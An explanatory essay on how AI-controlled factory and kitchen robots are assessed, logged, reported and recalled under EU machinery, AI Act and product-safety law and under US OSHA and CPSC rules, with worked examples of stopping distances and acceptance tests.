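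A plant can also become the manufacturer by making a *substantial modification*, which can be a software change. For example, the plant might retrain the policy so that the arm swings faster than the maker planned for. If the fence then needs an extra sensor that changes the safety controls, the plant has to assess the modified machine.

### Which robots need an outside examination

The Machinery Regulation requires a notified body for six categories of product. Four have little to do with robots: removable mechanical transmission devices, the guards for those devices, vehicle servicing lifts, and portable cartridge-operated tools such as some nail guns. The other two concern machine learning:

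- safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour is wholly or partly "self-evolving"
- machinery with such systems built in, if nobody has sold those systems separately, and "in respect only of those systems".

A *safety function* removes or reduces a risk, as when software stops an arm because a camera has detected a person. If the factory robot's maker builds in such a system, the notified body examines it. The notified body doesn't have to examine the policy that picks up parts unless that policy also performs a safety function.

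A second list has 19 categories, including many saws and other workshop machines, as well as protective devices that detect people. Manufacturers may assess these products themselves if they follow *harmonised standards*, which the EU has listed as a way to meet the law, and if those standards cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise they need a notified body.

The manufacturer assesses everything else itself. This includes an ordinary factory robot behind a fence, even if a neural network controls every movement, provided that no machine-learning system is used to keep people safe.

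### Whether a frozen model "evolves"

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". On a narrow reading, the term covers only systems that keep learning after sale. On a wide reading, it also covers a model that learned during training and no longer changes, which describes the vast majority of AI systems in use.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues for the wide reading. It says the unpredictability comes from how a model acquired its behaviour, and freezing the model doesn't remove it. A frozen network used to detect danger still has to respond to patterns that are new to it. Intertek cites expert interpretations without naming the experts, and more companies would need the kind of service it sells if the wide reading prevailed.

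Mahler treats the term as a synonym for self-learning, which is closer to the narrow reading. His example is a robot that gets better at avoiding obstacles by learning from past encounters. He worries that such a robot could behave in ways its risk assessment did not cover.

The Regulation's text supports both readings. It requires manufacturers to assess hazards that might arise during a machine's life as an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, which makes most sense for a machine that changes after sale. But the recital that justifies the stricter rules, which Mahler quotes, refers to "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity", and a frozen network is just as opaque and as dependent on its training data as one that keeps learning. EU courts consider a law's purpose as well as its wording, so a manufacturer can't safely rely on either reading.

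A frozen model is useful to a tester because results from before the sale still apply until the next update. But many robots will get updates. If the factory robot's maker retrains the policy every month on runs from customers' plants, the robot's behaviour will keep changing even though the network never learns on its own.

The European Commission is writing a legally non-binding guide to the Regulation that may address the question. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an expert group approved the first four chapters on 5 November 2026, covering cybersecurity, seats and restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines. In October, the guide's editors had not fully approved the drafts on AI-supported safety functions. When IBF Solutions updated its account on 11 November, manufacturers had ten weeks left before the Regulation applied.

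The dispute matters less for a device that detects people and is sold separately, because the second list already covers it. Its maker can avoid a notified body only by following suitable harmonised standards. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, reported in August 2026 that no harmonised standards under the Regulation dealt with AI yet (*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026). The dispute matters most when a robot's maker builds its own frozen detection system into the robot. Until someone settles the dispute, the cautious choice is to pay for the outside examination.

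### The Digital Omnibus

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems in areas such as training data, accuracy, robustness and human oversight. Mahler explains that an AI safety component in a machine counts as high-risk if the law on machinery also requires a third-party assessment. The maker of a robot with such a component would have had to comply with both laws.

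On 27 July 2026, the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a *delegated act*, a rule that it adopts under powers granted by the EU's legislators. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

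The legislators did this because the two laws might overlap. Mahler found that both required human oversight and record-keeping, in slightly different terms. EUROGIP explains that a manufacturer should no longer need one assessment of a safety component under the AI Act and another of the whole machine under the Machinery Regulation. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that members of the Parliament approved the wider package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

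VDMA, a machine builders' association, supported moving machinery out of the directly applicable rules. But during the negotiations it complained about complicated new provisions and recommended keeping the original rules if lawmakers couldn't agree on a real simplification.

Trade unionists object that the change leaves workers without protection in the meantime. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), written for the European Trade Union Confederation, describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person, with no record to show why. Ståhl and Romani argue that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplication and that nobody knows how completely the Act's safeguards will carry over. Manufacturers may use AI Act standards during the transition, but a standard can only explain how to meet a legal duty,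 not create one. industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, called the proposed change a "significant regulatory gap".

Moving machinery to another law adds no delay beyond the Omnibus's general postponement if the Commission meets its deadline, which weakens the objection about timing. The AI Act's high-risk requirements were not due to apply to machinery until August 2027, and the Omnibus postponed them to 2 August 2028 even for products that stayed under the Act. Workers would therefore have waited the extra year even if machinery had not been moved.

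The objection about content is stronger. The delegated act must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. It does not have to reflect the duties of organisations that use high-risk AI, including an employer's duty to inform workers before introducing it. The Machinery Regulation deals with design and construction, so a duty on employers would fit awkwardly there. General EU law on safety at work fills part of the gap by requiring employers to consult workers about new technology.

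The dispute over frozen models could create a larger gap. If the narrow reading is right, a frozen safety system built into a robot may not need assessment by a notified body. On Mahler's account of the AI Act's test, the system would then not be high-risk either, so the delegated act's requirements wouldn't apply to it. Most AI safety functions in robots could go without both checks, even if the Commission acts promptly.

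The delegated act was still pending on 6 August 2026, according to EUROGIP. Once the Commission adopts it, the European Parliament and the EU's member governments have two months to object and can extend this by another two. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission has to adopt the act by about the start of April 2028. Manufacturers would need the text much earlier to design for it.

Meanwhile, the requirement for a notified body still starts in January 2027. CEN-CENELEC's *‘Don’t Stop Me Now’* reports that some industry associations wanted to defer the AI-related assessments by at least two more years. The trade union confederation replied that notified bodies can get accreditation even without harmonised standards. They can, but without an agreed standard, two notified bodies might demand different evidence for the same camera system.

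### What the standards measure

Standards turn general requirements, such as preventing dangerous contact, into specific ones that an engineer can test. They are voluntary, but a product that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. Three international standards are most relevant to these robots.

| Standard | Robots covered | What it deals with | Minimum task performance |
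|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 (2025) | Industrial robots and the installations around them | Stopping, speed and force limits, guards, reliability of safety controls | None |
| ISO 13482 (2014) | Personal care robots, including mobile servant robots | Contact with people, stability, hazards from wrong autonomous decisions | None |
| ISO 25785-1 (expected in 2028) | Industrial mobile robots that must actively balance | Safety of robots that can fall if they lose power or control | Not settled until publication |

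The revision of ISO 13482 extends the standard from personal care robots to service robots in general. ISO 25785-1 is meant for machines such as humanoids.

Stopping distance is an example of how such tests work. ISO 13855, a standard for positioning safety sensors, uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. If the factory robot's sensor and brakes take half a second in total to stop its arm, a person can walk 0.8 metres before it stops. The sensor therefore has to detect people at least 0.8 metres from the danger, plus an allowance for things like a person's outstretched arm. If an update makes the robot's arm faster, so that stopping it takes 0.7 seconds, the 0.8 metres rises to 1.12 metres.

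Engineers can test such controls without understanding the policy, because the controls limit the arm whatever the policy commands. But limits on speed and force can't prevent harm done slowly and gently. A kitchen robot could stay within them while putting the grandfather's tablets in the bin or a cracked glass in the rack.

ISO 13482 comes closest to covering learned behaviour, because it treats wrong autonomous decisions as a hazard. A maker would have to consider what happens if the robot mistakes a child's hand for a cup. But it doesn't specify how many test runs a trained policy needs or what error rate is acceptable.

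Other standards cover performance. ISO 9283 describes how to test the accuracy and repeatability of an industrial arm, such as how closely it returns to the same position, and the ISO 18646 series describes tests for service robots. Neither sets a score that a robot must reach before sale. An arm that returns to a programmed point within a tenth of a millimetre can still fail to find an oily part in a bin.

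The Machinery Regulation requires machines to be "fit for their function", but it attaches no success rate to the phrase. The requirement appears among the principles of safe design, in a law whose stated subject is health and safety. A crane that drops its rated load clearly fails it, but a factory robot that loads 53 parts an hour when the supplier promised 80 probably doesn't.

### The United States and China

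The United States has no general equivalent of the CE mark for robots. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace regulator, says it has no standards specific to the robotics industry and relies on broader rules, such as those on machine guarding and an employer's general duty to keep the workplace free of serious recognised hazards. The US version of ISO 10218 is voluntary. Many kinds of electrical equipment for workplaces need certification from a recognised testing laboratory, but the certification mainly covers dangers such as shock and fire. US law therefore puts more of the responsibility for the safety of factory robots on employers than EU law does.

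The US Consumer Product Safety Commission doesn't approve products, including home robots, before they are sold. Manufacturers have to certify products covered by one of its specific safety rules, but it has no such rule for household robots as a class.

China requires products in an official catalogue, which includes many household electrical appliances, to be certified and carry the CCC mark. The kitchen robot needs the mark if it fits one of the catalogue's categories. China also has a voluntary mark for robots, called CR.

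### Classifying the two robots

The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment. The kitchen robot does housework and probably has Wi-Fi, so it would most likely come under the Radio Equipment Directive. That directive includes safety requirements, but the manufacturer can generally assess for itself whether the robot meets them. EU law therefore probably doesn't require an independent examination of the robot, even though it carries knives around a toddler. It does require one for a cartridge-operated nail gun.

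The classification depends on the robot's intended use. If the maker sells the same robot to cafés, it is no longer a domestic appliance and the Machinery Regulation applies. A humanoid sold for both housework and warehouse work would be harder to classify than a robot that only clears tables.

| Robot | Main EU safety law | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Factory robot behind a fence with a conventional safety switch | Machinery Regulation | The manufacturer, which may be the plant |
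| Factory robot without a fence, whose built-in person detector keeps learning | Machinery Regulation | A notified body for the detector, the manufacturer for the rest |
| The same robot with a frozen detector | Machinery Regulation | The manufacturer, and on the wide reading a notified body for the detector |
| Kitchen robot for homes | Probably the Radio Equipment Directive | Usually the manufacturer |
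| Kitchen robot for cafés, with a frozen network that keeps knives away from people | Machinery Regulation | The manufacturer, and on the wide reading a notified body for that network |

The home version could still come under the AI Act directly, because the Omnibus did not change how the Act treats radio equipment. But the Act's requirements for high-risk systems would apply only if the law on radio equipment required a third-party assessment, which it usually doesn't for physical safety.

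None of these routes shows a buyer how often the robot succeeds, so the plant should put an acceptance test in the contract. Suppose the plant will accept at most 5 scrapped parts in 10,000. By the rule of three, the robot would need to load 6,000 parts in a row without scrapping one, which takes about 67 hours at 90 parts an hour. As with breakages, a longer test that allows a few scrapped parts would be fairer to the supplier.

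A family can't run a test like that. If the robot doesn't do what the seller promised, EU consumer law may entitle the family to a repair, replacement or refund, but only after the purchase. A consumer organisation could buy several robots, test them over a few thousand meals and publish the results.

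## Who receives the records and can act after sale

Checks before sale and tests by consumer organisations each cover only one version of a robot. Later updates introduce many faults, which first show up in logs that often only the maker can read. The authorities that can order a recall don't see those logs unless they ask for them or someone reports a problem.

Suppose both robots get a faulty update. The factory robot's new policy swings the arm faster, so it needs 0.7 seconds to stop instead of 0.5. Opening the gate in the fence triggers a stop, and the gate is 0.9 metres from the gripper. A worker who walks in to free a jammed part covers that distance in 0.56 seconds, while the arm is still moving, and loses a fingertip. In the home, the update makes the kitchen robot squeeze thin glasses too hard. One shatters beside the grandfather, and a shard cuts a tendon in his hand. He needs surgery.

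### What the factory robot has to record

The European Union's Machinery Regulation contains two logging duties in section 1.2.1 of Annex III.

| What the machine must record | Which machines | How long | Who may request it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data about interventions, and the versions of safety software uploaded after sale | All machinery in scope | Five years after the upload | A competent national authority, with a reasoned request |
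| Data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems | Machines with fully or partly "self-evolving" behaviour, designed to work with varying autonomy | One year after collection | The same |

The Regulation doesn't define "intervention", but section 1.1.9 uses the word for someone getting into or changing a machine's hardware or software. On that reading, the five-year log should show the faulty update, but probably not someone freeing a jammed part. Section 1.1.9 also requires the machine to identify the software it needs to operate safely and to make that information easily available at any time, so the plant can at least find out which version was running.

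The one-year record would be more useful to an investigator, because it could show when the safety system detected the worker and what it did next. But it covers only the safety system, so the maker doesn't have to keep data on why the policy swung the arm so fast. If "self-evolving" excludes frozen models, a frozen person detector doesn't need this record. The maker may also delete the data after a year, so data from the first accident could be gone if the same fault injures someone at another plant 14 months later.

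Both records exist "exclusively" to demonstrate that the machine meets Annex III, so these provisions do not give the injured worker, the plant or its insurer a right to see them. The EU's Data Act separately gives users of connected products a right to much of the data those products generate, but generally not to conclusions the maker has derived from that data. A plant should still write access to the safety logs, and a longer retention period for them, into its purchase contract.

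The format of the records is also unsettled. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026) lists a draft European standard, prEN 50742, that covers tracing logs and collecting evidence about software changes.

### From the plant to a recall

The plant must first handle the accident as an employer. EU law requires employers to keep a list of accidents that leave a worker off work for more than three working days and to report accidents under national law, so the deadline and the authority depend on the country. A labour inspector can usually stop the machine in that plant, but other plants may be running the same update.

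Under the Machinery Regulation, a maker that has reason to believe its robot doesn't meet the requirements must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it. If the robot also presents a risk, the maker must immediately inform the authorities in every EU country where it sold the robot. An accident alone doesn't trigger these duties, so a maker that blames the worker for approaching the robot too fast could conclude that it has nothing to report. The pending delegated act on AI may close part of this gap.

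*Market surveillance authorities* are the national bodies that check products on sale and in use. Under *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020*, they can demand documents and data, inspect premises without warning, and buy a robot under a false name to take it apart. They can also demand access to embedded software if they need it to judge whether the robot complies.

If the authority finds that the robot breaks the rules, it must require the maker to fix the problem within a reasonable period. The maker normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the authority decides, unless the matter is urgent. If the maker doesn't fix the problem, the authority must withdraw or recall the robot, or restrict its sale. Other EU countries and the Commission then have three months to object. The authority can also require a recall of a robot that meets every requirement but still presents a risk, which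 matters for learned behaviour that no standard covers yet.

The Regulation defines a recall as getting the product back from users. After a bad software update, restoring the old version would be much faster than shipping robot arms back to the factory, and an authority could probably require the rollback as a corrective action.

Accident reports can also change which robots need an outside examination before sale. Every five years, EU countries must send the Commission data on accidents and serious "close calls" involving the listed categories of machinery and any others that concern them. The Commission can then amend the list. This process is far too slow to stop a faulty update, but it gives inspectors a reason to record when a robot was involved in an accident or close call.

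### Supervising a mobile robot remotely

Section 3.2.4 of Annex III covers *autonomous mobile machinery*, which moves and works without a person continually controlling it. It wouldn't apply to a factory arm bolted to the floor, but it would if the plant put the arm on wheels to serve several drills. "Where relevant", such a machine needs a supervisory function that meets these conditions:

- The supervisor receives information remotely and gets a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning in its working area.
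- The machine alerts the supervisor to present or impending danger that requires intervention.
- The supervisor can only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state.
- These commands work only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working.
- The machine can't operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

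The machine's own control system must perform the safety functions even when a supervisor gives the orders, so a slow connection or a distracted supervisor should not be enough to cause an accident.

The list of permitted commands leaves out much of what remote workers do for robots today. For example, a person who marks where to grasp an oily part does more than stop the machine, start it or move it to safety. The maker may have to treat that person as a remote driver, for whom other requirements apply.

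Read literally, the rule could also hinder a fleet-wide stop, because nobody can watch thousands of working areas at once. To solve this, each robot could regularly check whether its software version is still approved and stop safely by itself if it isn't. The Commission's guide to the Regulation would be a good place to settle this.

These rules would cover the café version of the kitchen robot but probably not the home version, even when a remote worker moves its arm beside a toddler.

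### From the kitchen to a recall

Only the maker and the family know about the accident at first, and the maker may know only that the force on the gripper jumped. If the family complains to the shop, the shop must pass the information on to the maker.

The maker then has a clearer duty than it would for the factory robot. Under *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), the European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, it must report an accident to the authorities of the country where it happened "without undue delay" after learning of it, using the online Safety Business Gateway. The Regulation has applied since 13 December 2024, according to European Union guidelines. Much of it doesn't apply to products covered by other EU safety laws, such as radio equipment, but the accident and recall rules do apply where those laws have no equivalent, according to its preamble.

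The reporting duty covers deaths and "serious adverse effects" on health, whether permanent or temporary. An injury that needs tendon surgery should count, but a small cut might not, and 50 broken glasses with no injury wouldn't. The report must give the robot's type and identification number, and the circumstances if known. It doesn't have to include the software version, though authorities can request other relevant information. Unless they ask for it, they could receive reports from three countries without learning that all three robots had installed the same update the day before the accidents.

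A maker also has to act on dangers it finds, even if no one has been hurt. European Union guidelines give the example of a company that discovers its folding chair can collapse. It has to take corrective measures, inform consumers and notify the authorities. A kitchen robot that crushes glasses in the maker's test kitchen would be a similar case if the same version is already in homes.

Authorities tell each other about serious risks through a system called Safety Gate. The country that took or learned of a corrective measure has four working days to enter it, and the Commission has four more to check it and pass it on. Together, these limits usually come to at least ten calendar days, in which 10,000 kitchen robots would clear up after about 300,000 meals. The law is therefore too slow to replace the maker's own emergency stop, and is more useful against a maker that refuses to act.

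### Reports in the United States

Under American law, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) handles the factory accident, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) handles the one in the home.

| Accident | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | What the recipient can order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory, EU | The plant | National labour authority | Set by national law | Usually a stop in that plant |
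| Factory, EU | The maker, if it has reason to believe the robot breaks the rules and presents a risk | Market surveillance authority | Immediately | Correction, sales ban or recall |
| Home, EU | The maker | Market surveillance authority | Without undue delay | Correction, sales ban or recall |
| Factory, US | The plant | OSHA | 8 hours for a death; 24 for a hospital admission, amputation or lost eye | A fine and a fix at that workplace |
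| Home, US | Maker, importer, distributor or retailer | CPSC | 24 hours after obtaining reportable information | A recall, after a formal hearing |

The lost fingertip counts as an amputation, so the American plant has to report it to OSHA within a day. OSHA can inspect the plant, cite it and require it to remove the hazard, but the fine for one serious violation is under $20,000. To shut down a dangerous machine over the employer's objection, OSHA generally needs a court order. It can't recall the robot, and its findings don't automatically go to the 40 other plants that may have installed the same update.

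Nathan Sanders and colleagues at North Carolina State University searched OSHA's severe-injury reports from 2015 to 2022 and found 77 robot accidents, most of them with stationary robots. Larry Layne, a researcher at the federal institute for occupational safety, found 41 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2017 in a separate national record of workplace deaths. Both had to search written descriptions for words such as "robot", so they would have missed a report that mentioned only "the machine".

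These counts don't give a rate, because nobody recorded how many hours people spent near the robots. They also miss most of the harm in robotic warehouses. If a worker strains her back keeping up with a robot that never touches her, the report may not mention the robot. The descriptions rarely identify the software, so an analyst can't tell a trained policy from a fixed program, or one version from another.

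In a case like the kitchen accident, the company must tell the CPSC about a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or about an unreasonable risk of serious injury. It can take up to ten working days to investigate whether it has something to report. The law restricts what the CPSC can publish from these reports, so other families may hear nothing until a recall. Most recalls are voluntary, but the agency can ask a court to act faster against an imminent hazard. Federal law bans anyone from selling a recalled product, according to the CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026).

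The CPSC also collects hospital records, which don't depend on the maker's honesty. They come from a sample of about 100 emergency departments, according to Mondaq's *Democratic Lawmakers Urge CPSC To Halt NEISS Modernization Efforts*. Each record usually contains the product, the injured body part, the diagnosis, what happened to the patient, basic demographic details and a short account of the accident. It doesn't usually include the software version, and a nurse treating the grandfather would have no reason to ask for it. If those hospitals see one in 50 of the country's emergency patients, 200 injuries a year from one kitchen robot would produce about four records.

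The agency plans to replace the system in 2027 with one that covers all 50 states and uses electronic health records and AI to find rare hazards sooner. Democratic lawmakers asked it to stop, alleging that it was pressing hospitals to send a private contractor patients' names and addresses, which the old system did not collect. Including more hospitals would help with rare injuries, but hospitals still couldn't record a software version unless someone told them what it was.

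### The CPSC's present condition

The CPSC can again use its full powers because two new commissioners restored its quorum on 8 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Nominates Peter Feldman To Serve As CPSC Chairman And Commissioner* (2026) explains that the commission can now advance rules, vote on enforcement and issue guidance, none of which it could do without a quorum. President Trump removed three commissioners in May 2025, and an appeals court upheld the removals in September 2026, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Appeals court upholds firings of CPSC members* (2026). The ruling also means that commissioners can lose their jobs for angering a president, for example by pursuing a favoured company.

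Staffing at the CPSC is a separate problem. NewsChannel 5's *Consumer Reports investigation finds federal product safety agency shrinking* reports that full-time staff fell 16%, from 546 in 2024 to an estimated 459 in 2026, and that the agency eliminated its consumer ombudsman. The CPSC replied that it had issued more recalls, warnings and takedown notices than in any comparable period, and that critics "are measuring the wrong things".

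Both sides are using proxy metrics. A high number of recalls may mean better enforcement or more dangerous products, and an agency can raise the number by choosing easy cases. A smaller staff doesn't prove that protection is worse, either. But assessing a learned robot policy is hard and needs specialists, and the recall count is no evidence that the agency has them. Household robots have no specific safety rule, and neither do many other product categories, according to a Consumer Reports analyst in Scripps News' *Consumer Reports sounds alarm over federal product safety watchdog*.

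### Warnings from inside a company

Employees can learn of a danger long before an accident leads to a report. Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). He claims the company dismissed several of his safety concerns because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly, then fired him days after he raised concerns with executives.

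*Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025) reports Gruendel's claim that he warned Figure's robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. The newsletter The Rundown Robotics also reports his allegations that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door and that executives pushed to weaken safety measures. Figure denies the claims, saying it dismissed him for poor performance and will fight the case in court.

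These are one side's allegations, and no ruling on them appears to have been published. Dated written complaints would be stronger evidence than either side's account of a conversation, because a court could compare their dates with that of the dismissal, which OODA Loop's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* places in September 2025.

If the refrigerator incident happened as Gruendel describes and hurt nobody, OSHA's rapid-reporting rule wouldn't have applied to it. An outside inspector would want to know about near misses like this, and often only employees can report them. American law protects people who report dangerous consumer products, but they have only 180 days to file a retaliation complaint. People who report dangers at work usually have 30 days under federal law. EU law requires most companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal channel for such reports.

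A company can make warnings harder to suppress by letting the head of safety report directly to the board and by recording who rejected each warning and why. These measures won't help if the board is as eager as the executives to have the robot on sale.

### Four ways to check on a robot

The maker, the operator, an independent auditor or a regulator could take main responsibility for checking robots in service. American road safety has a working example of a regulator in this role. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies that make or run automated vehicles to report certain crashes. Under the version of the order that took effect in June 2025, they must report the more serious ones within five days.

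| | Access to data | Expertise | Independence | Cost | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker monitors itself | All the logs its robots send back | Knows the policy best | None | Low per robot | Can update or stop every robot |
| Operator audits | Its own results, plus any logs the maker shares | Knows the job, rarely the policy | Free of the maker, but has its own output targets | Staff time at every site | Can switch off its own robot and withhold payment |
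| Independent auditor | Whatever a contract or law grants | Potentially high, but few people have it | Depends on who chooses and pays | Fees | Usually none |
| Reports to a regulator | Reported events, and more on request | Spread over many products | Free of the companies, exposed to politics | Shared by companies and taxpayers | Fines, corrections and recalls |

Makers need to monitor their own robots because no one else can compare thousands of them and stop them within minutes. But makers also pay for every recall and lose sales when they admit a fault. The maker of the kitchen robot could sincerely decide that the grandfather knocked the glass himself, and nobody outside the company could check.

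A robot's operator sees results that never reach the maker's logs, such as bent parts in the scrap bin, and bears the losses. Monitoring by the operator works well in a plant with trained inspectors, though it works badly for injuries if the plant manager's bonus depends on output. A family can do no more than count what broke.

Unlike a competitor or customer, an auditor can see confidential logs from several makers and judge them all by the same method. But a maker that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. The Machinery Regulation addresses part of this problem by banning notified bodies from linking the pay of their assessors and top management to the number or results of assessments, and by requiring them to report refused and withdrawn certificates to the authority that appointed them. The maker still selects the body, though. It would be better for an insurer or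 a regulator to choose the auditor and for the maker to pay.

Auditing makers costs far less per robot than auditing sites, because a maker can spread the cost over many robots. Suppose an audit takes 20 days a year at $2,000 a day, or $40,000 in total. A maker with 10,000 robots would pay $4 per robot, while a plant with one robot would pay the whole $40,000 for it.

Mandatory reporting makes it illegal for a company to withhold a reportable injury. NHTSA's order applies if the automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so switching the system off just before impact doesn't exempt the crash from reporting. The reporting form also has a field for the software version, though companies can ask the agency to keep it confidential. A similar order for robots could cover any injury that occurs within 30 seconds of the policy controlling the arm, even if a remote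 worker had since taken over.

The company still writes the report, so it can leave things out. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of the crash, and Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. The regulators had the power to act, but they needed video of the crash to use it well. Crash reports also don't include miles driven, so a company with more reports may just have more cars on the road.

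A combination seems best to me. The maker should monitor its robots and stop them when necessary, the law should require it to report injuries along with the software version and total operating hours, and an auditor should check whether the reports are complete. For example, the auditor could ask a random sample of families about injuries. If the families describe 20 reportable injuries and the maker reported only 12 of them, its reports cover about 60% of the total, with a 95% interval of 39% to 78%. That interval is wide, but even at its upper end the maker is missing or hiding about a fifth of reportable injuries.

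Smaller makers would object, with some justification, that this favours large companies with legal departments. A regulator could reduce the burden by exempting trivial injuries and supplying a free reporting tool. It shouldn't exempt small makers from reporting serious injuries, because a faulty robot arm can injure someone just as badly whatever the size of the company that built it.

### Who checks performance claims

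These reporting duties all concern harm. If the kitchen robot is safe but leaves half the plates on the table, neither the CPSC nor a market surveillance authority has much reason to act.

The Machinery Regulation hardly deals with advertising. Sales literature must not contradict the instructions on health and safety, and literature that describes performance must repeat the instructions' information on emissions, such as noise. A supplier that exaggerates how many parts its robot loads per hour doesn't break either rule. The buyer's main protection is the acceptance test in its contract.

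Advertising law covers the family better. The US Federal Trade Commission requires companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they publish them. EU law bans misleading claims to consumers, and authorities or courts can require the seller to produce evidence. But these bodies usually investigate selected cases after sales begin, and no agency routinely tests whether a robot clears as many tables as advertised.

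A false claim about ordinary performance is much easier to expose than a rare danger. Suppose the maker advertises that the robot succeeds at 95% of meals, but a testing organisation runs 200 typical meals and the robot succeeds at 170. The observed rate is 85%, with a 95% interval of 79% to 89%, so the claim is very unlikely to be true under those conditions. The maker may reply that its own tests used a larger kitchen or allowed remote help. An advertised success rate should therefore state the test conditions, the number of runs, the software version and the amount of human help. After a major update, the maker should have to repeat the test or stop using the figure.

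A family can run a rougher test. Buyers in the EU usually have 14 days to return something they bought online, though heavy use can reduce the refund. At three meals a day, the family can watch the robot 42 times in that period. A robot that succeeds 95% of the time would fail at seven or more of those meals in fewer than one home in 200, so a family that counts seven failures has good reason to return it.
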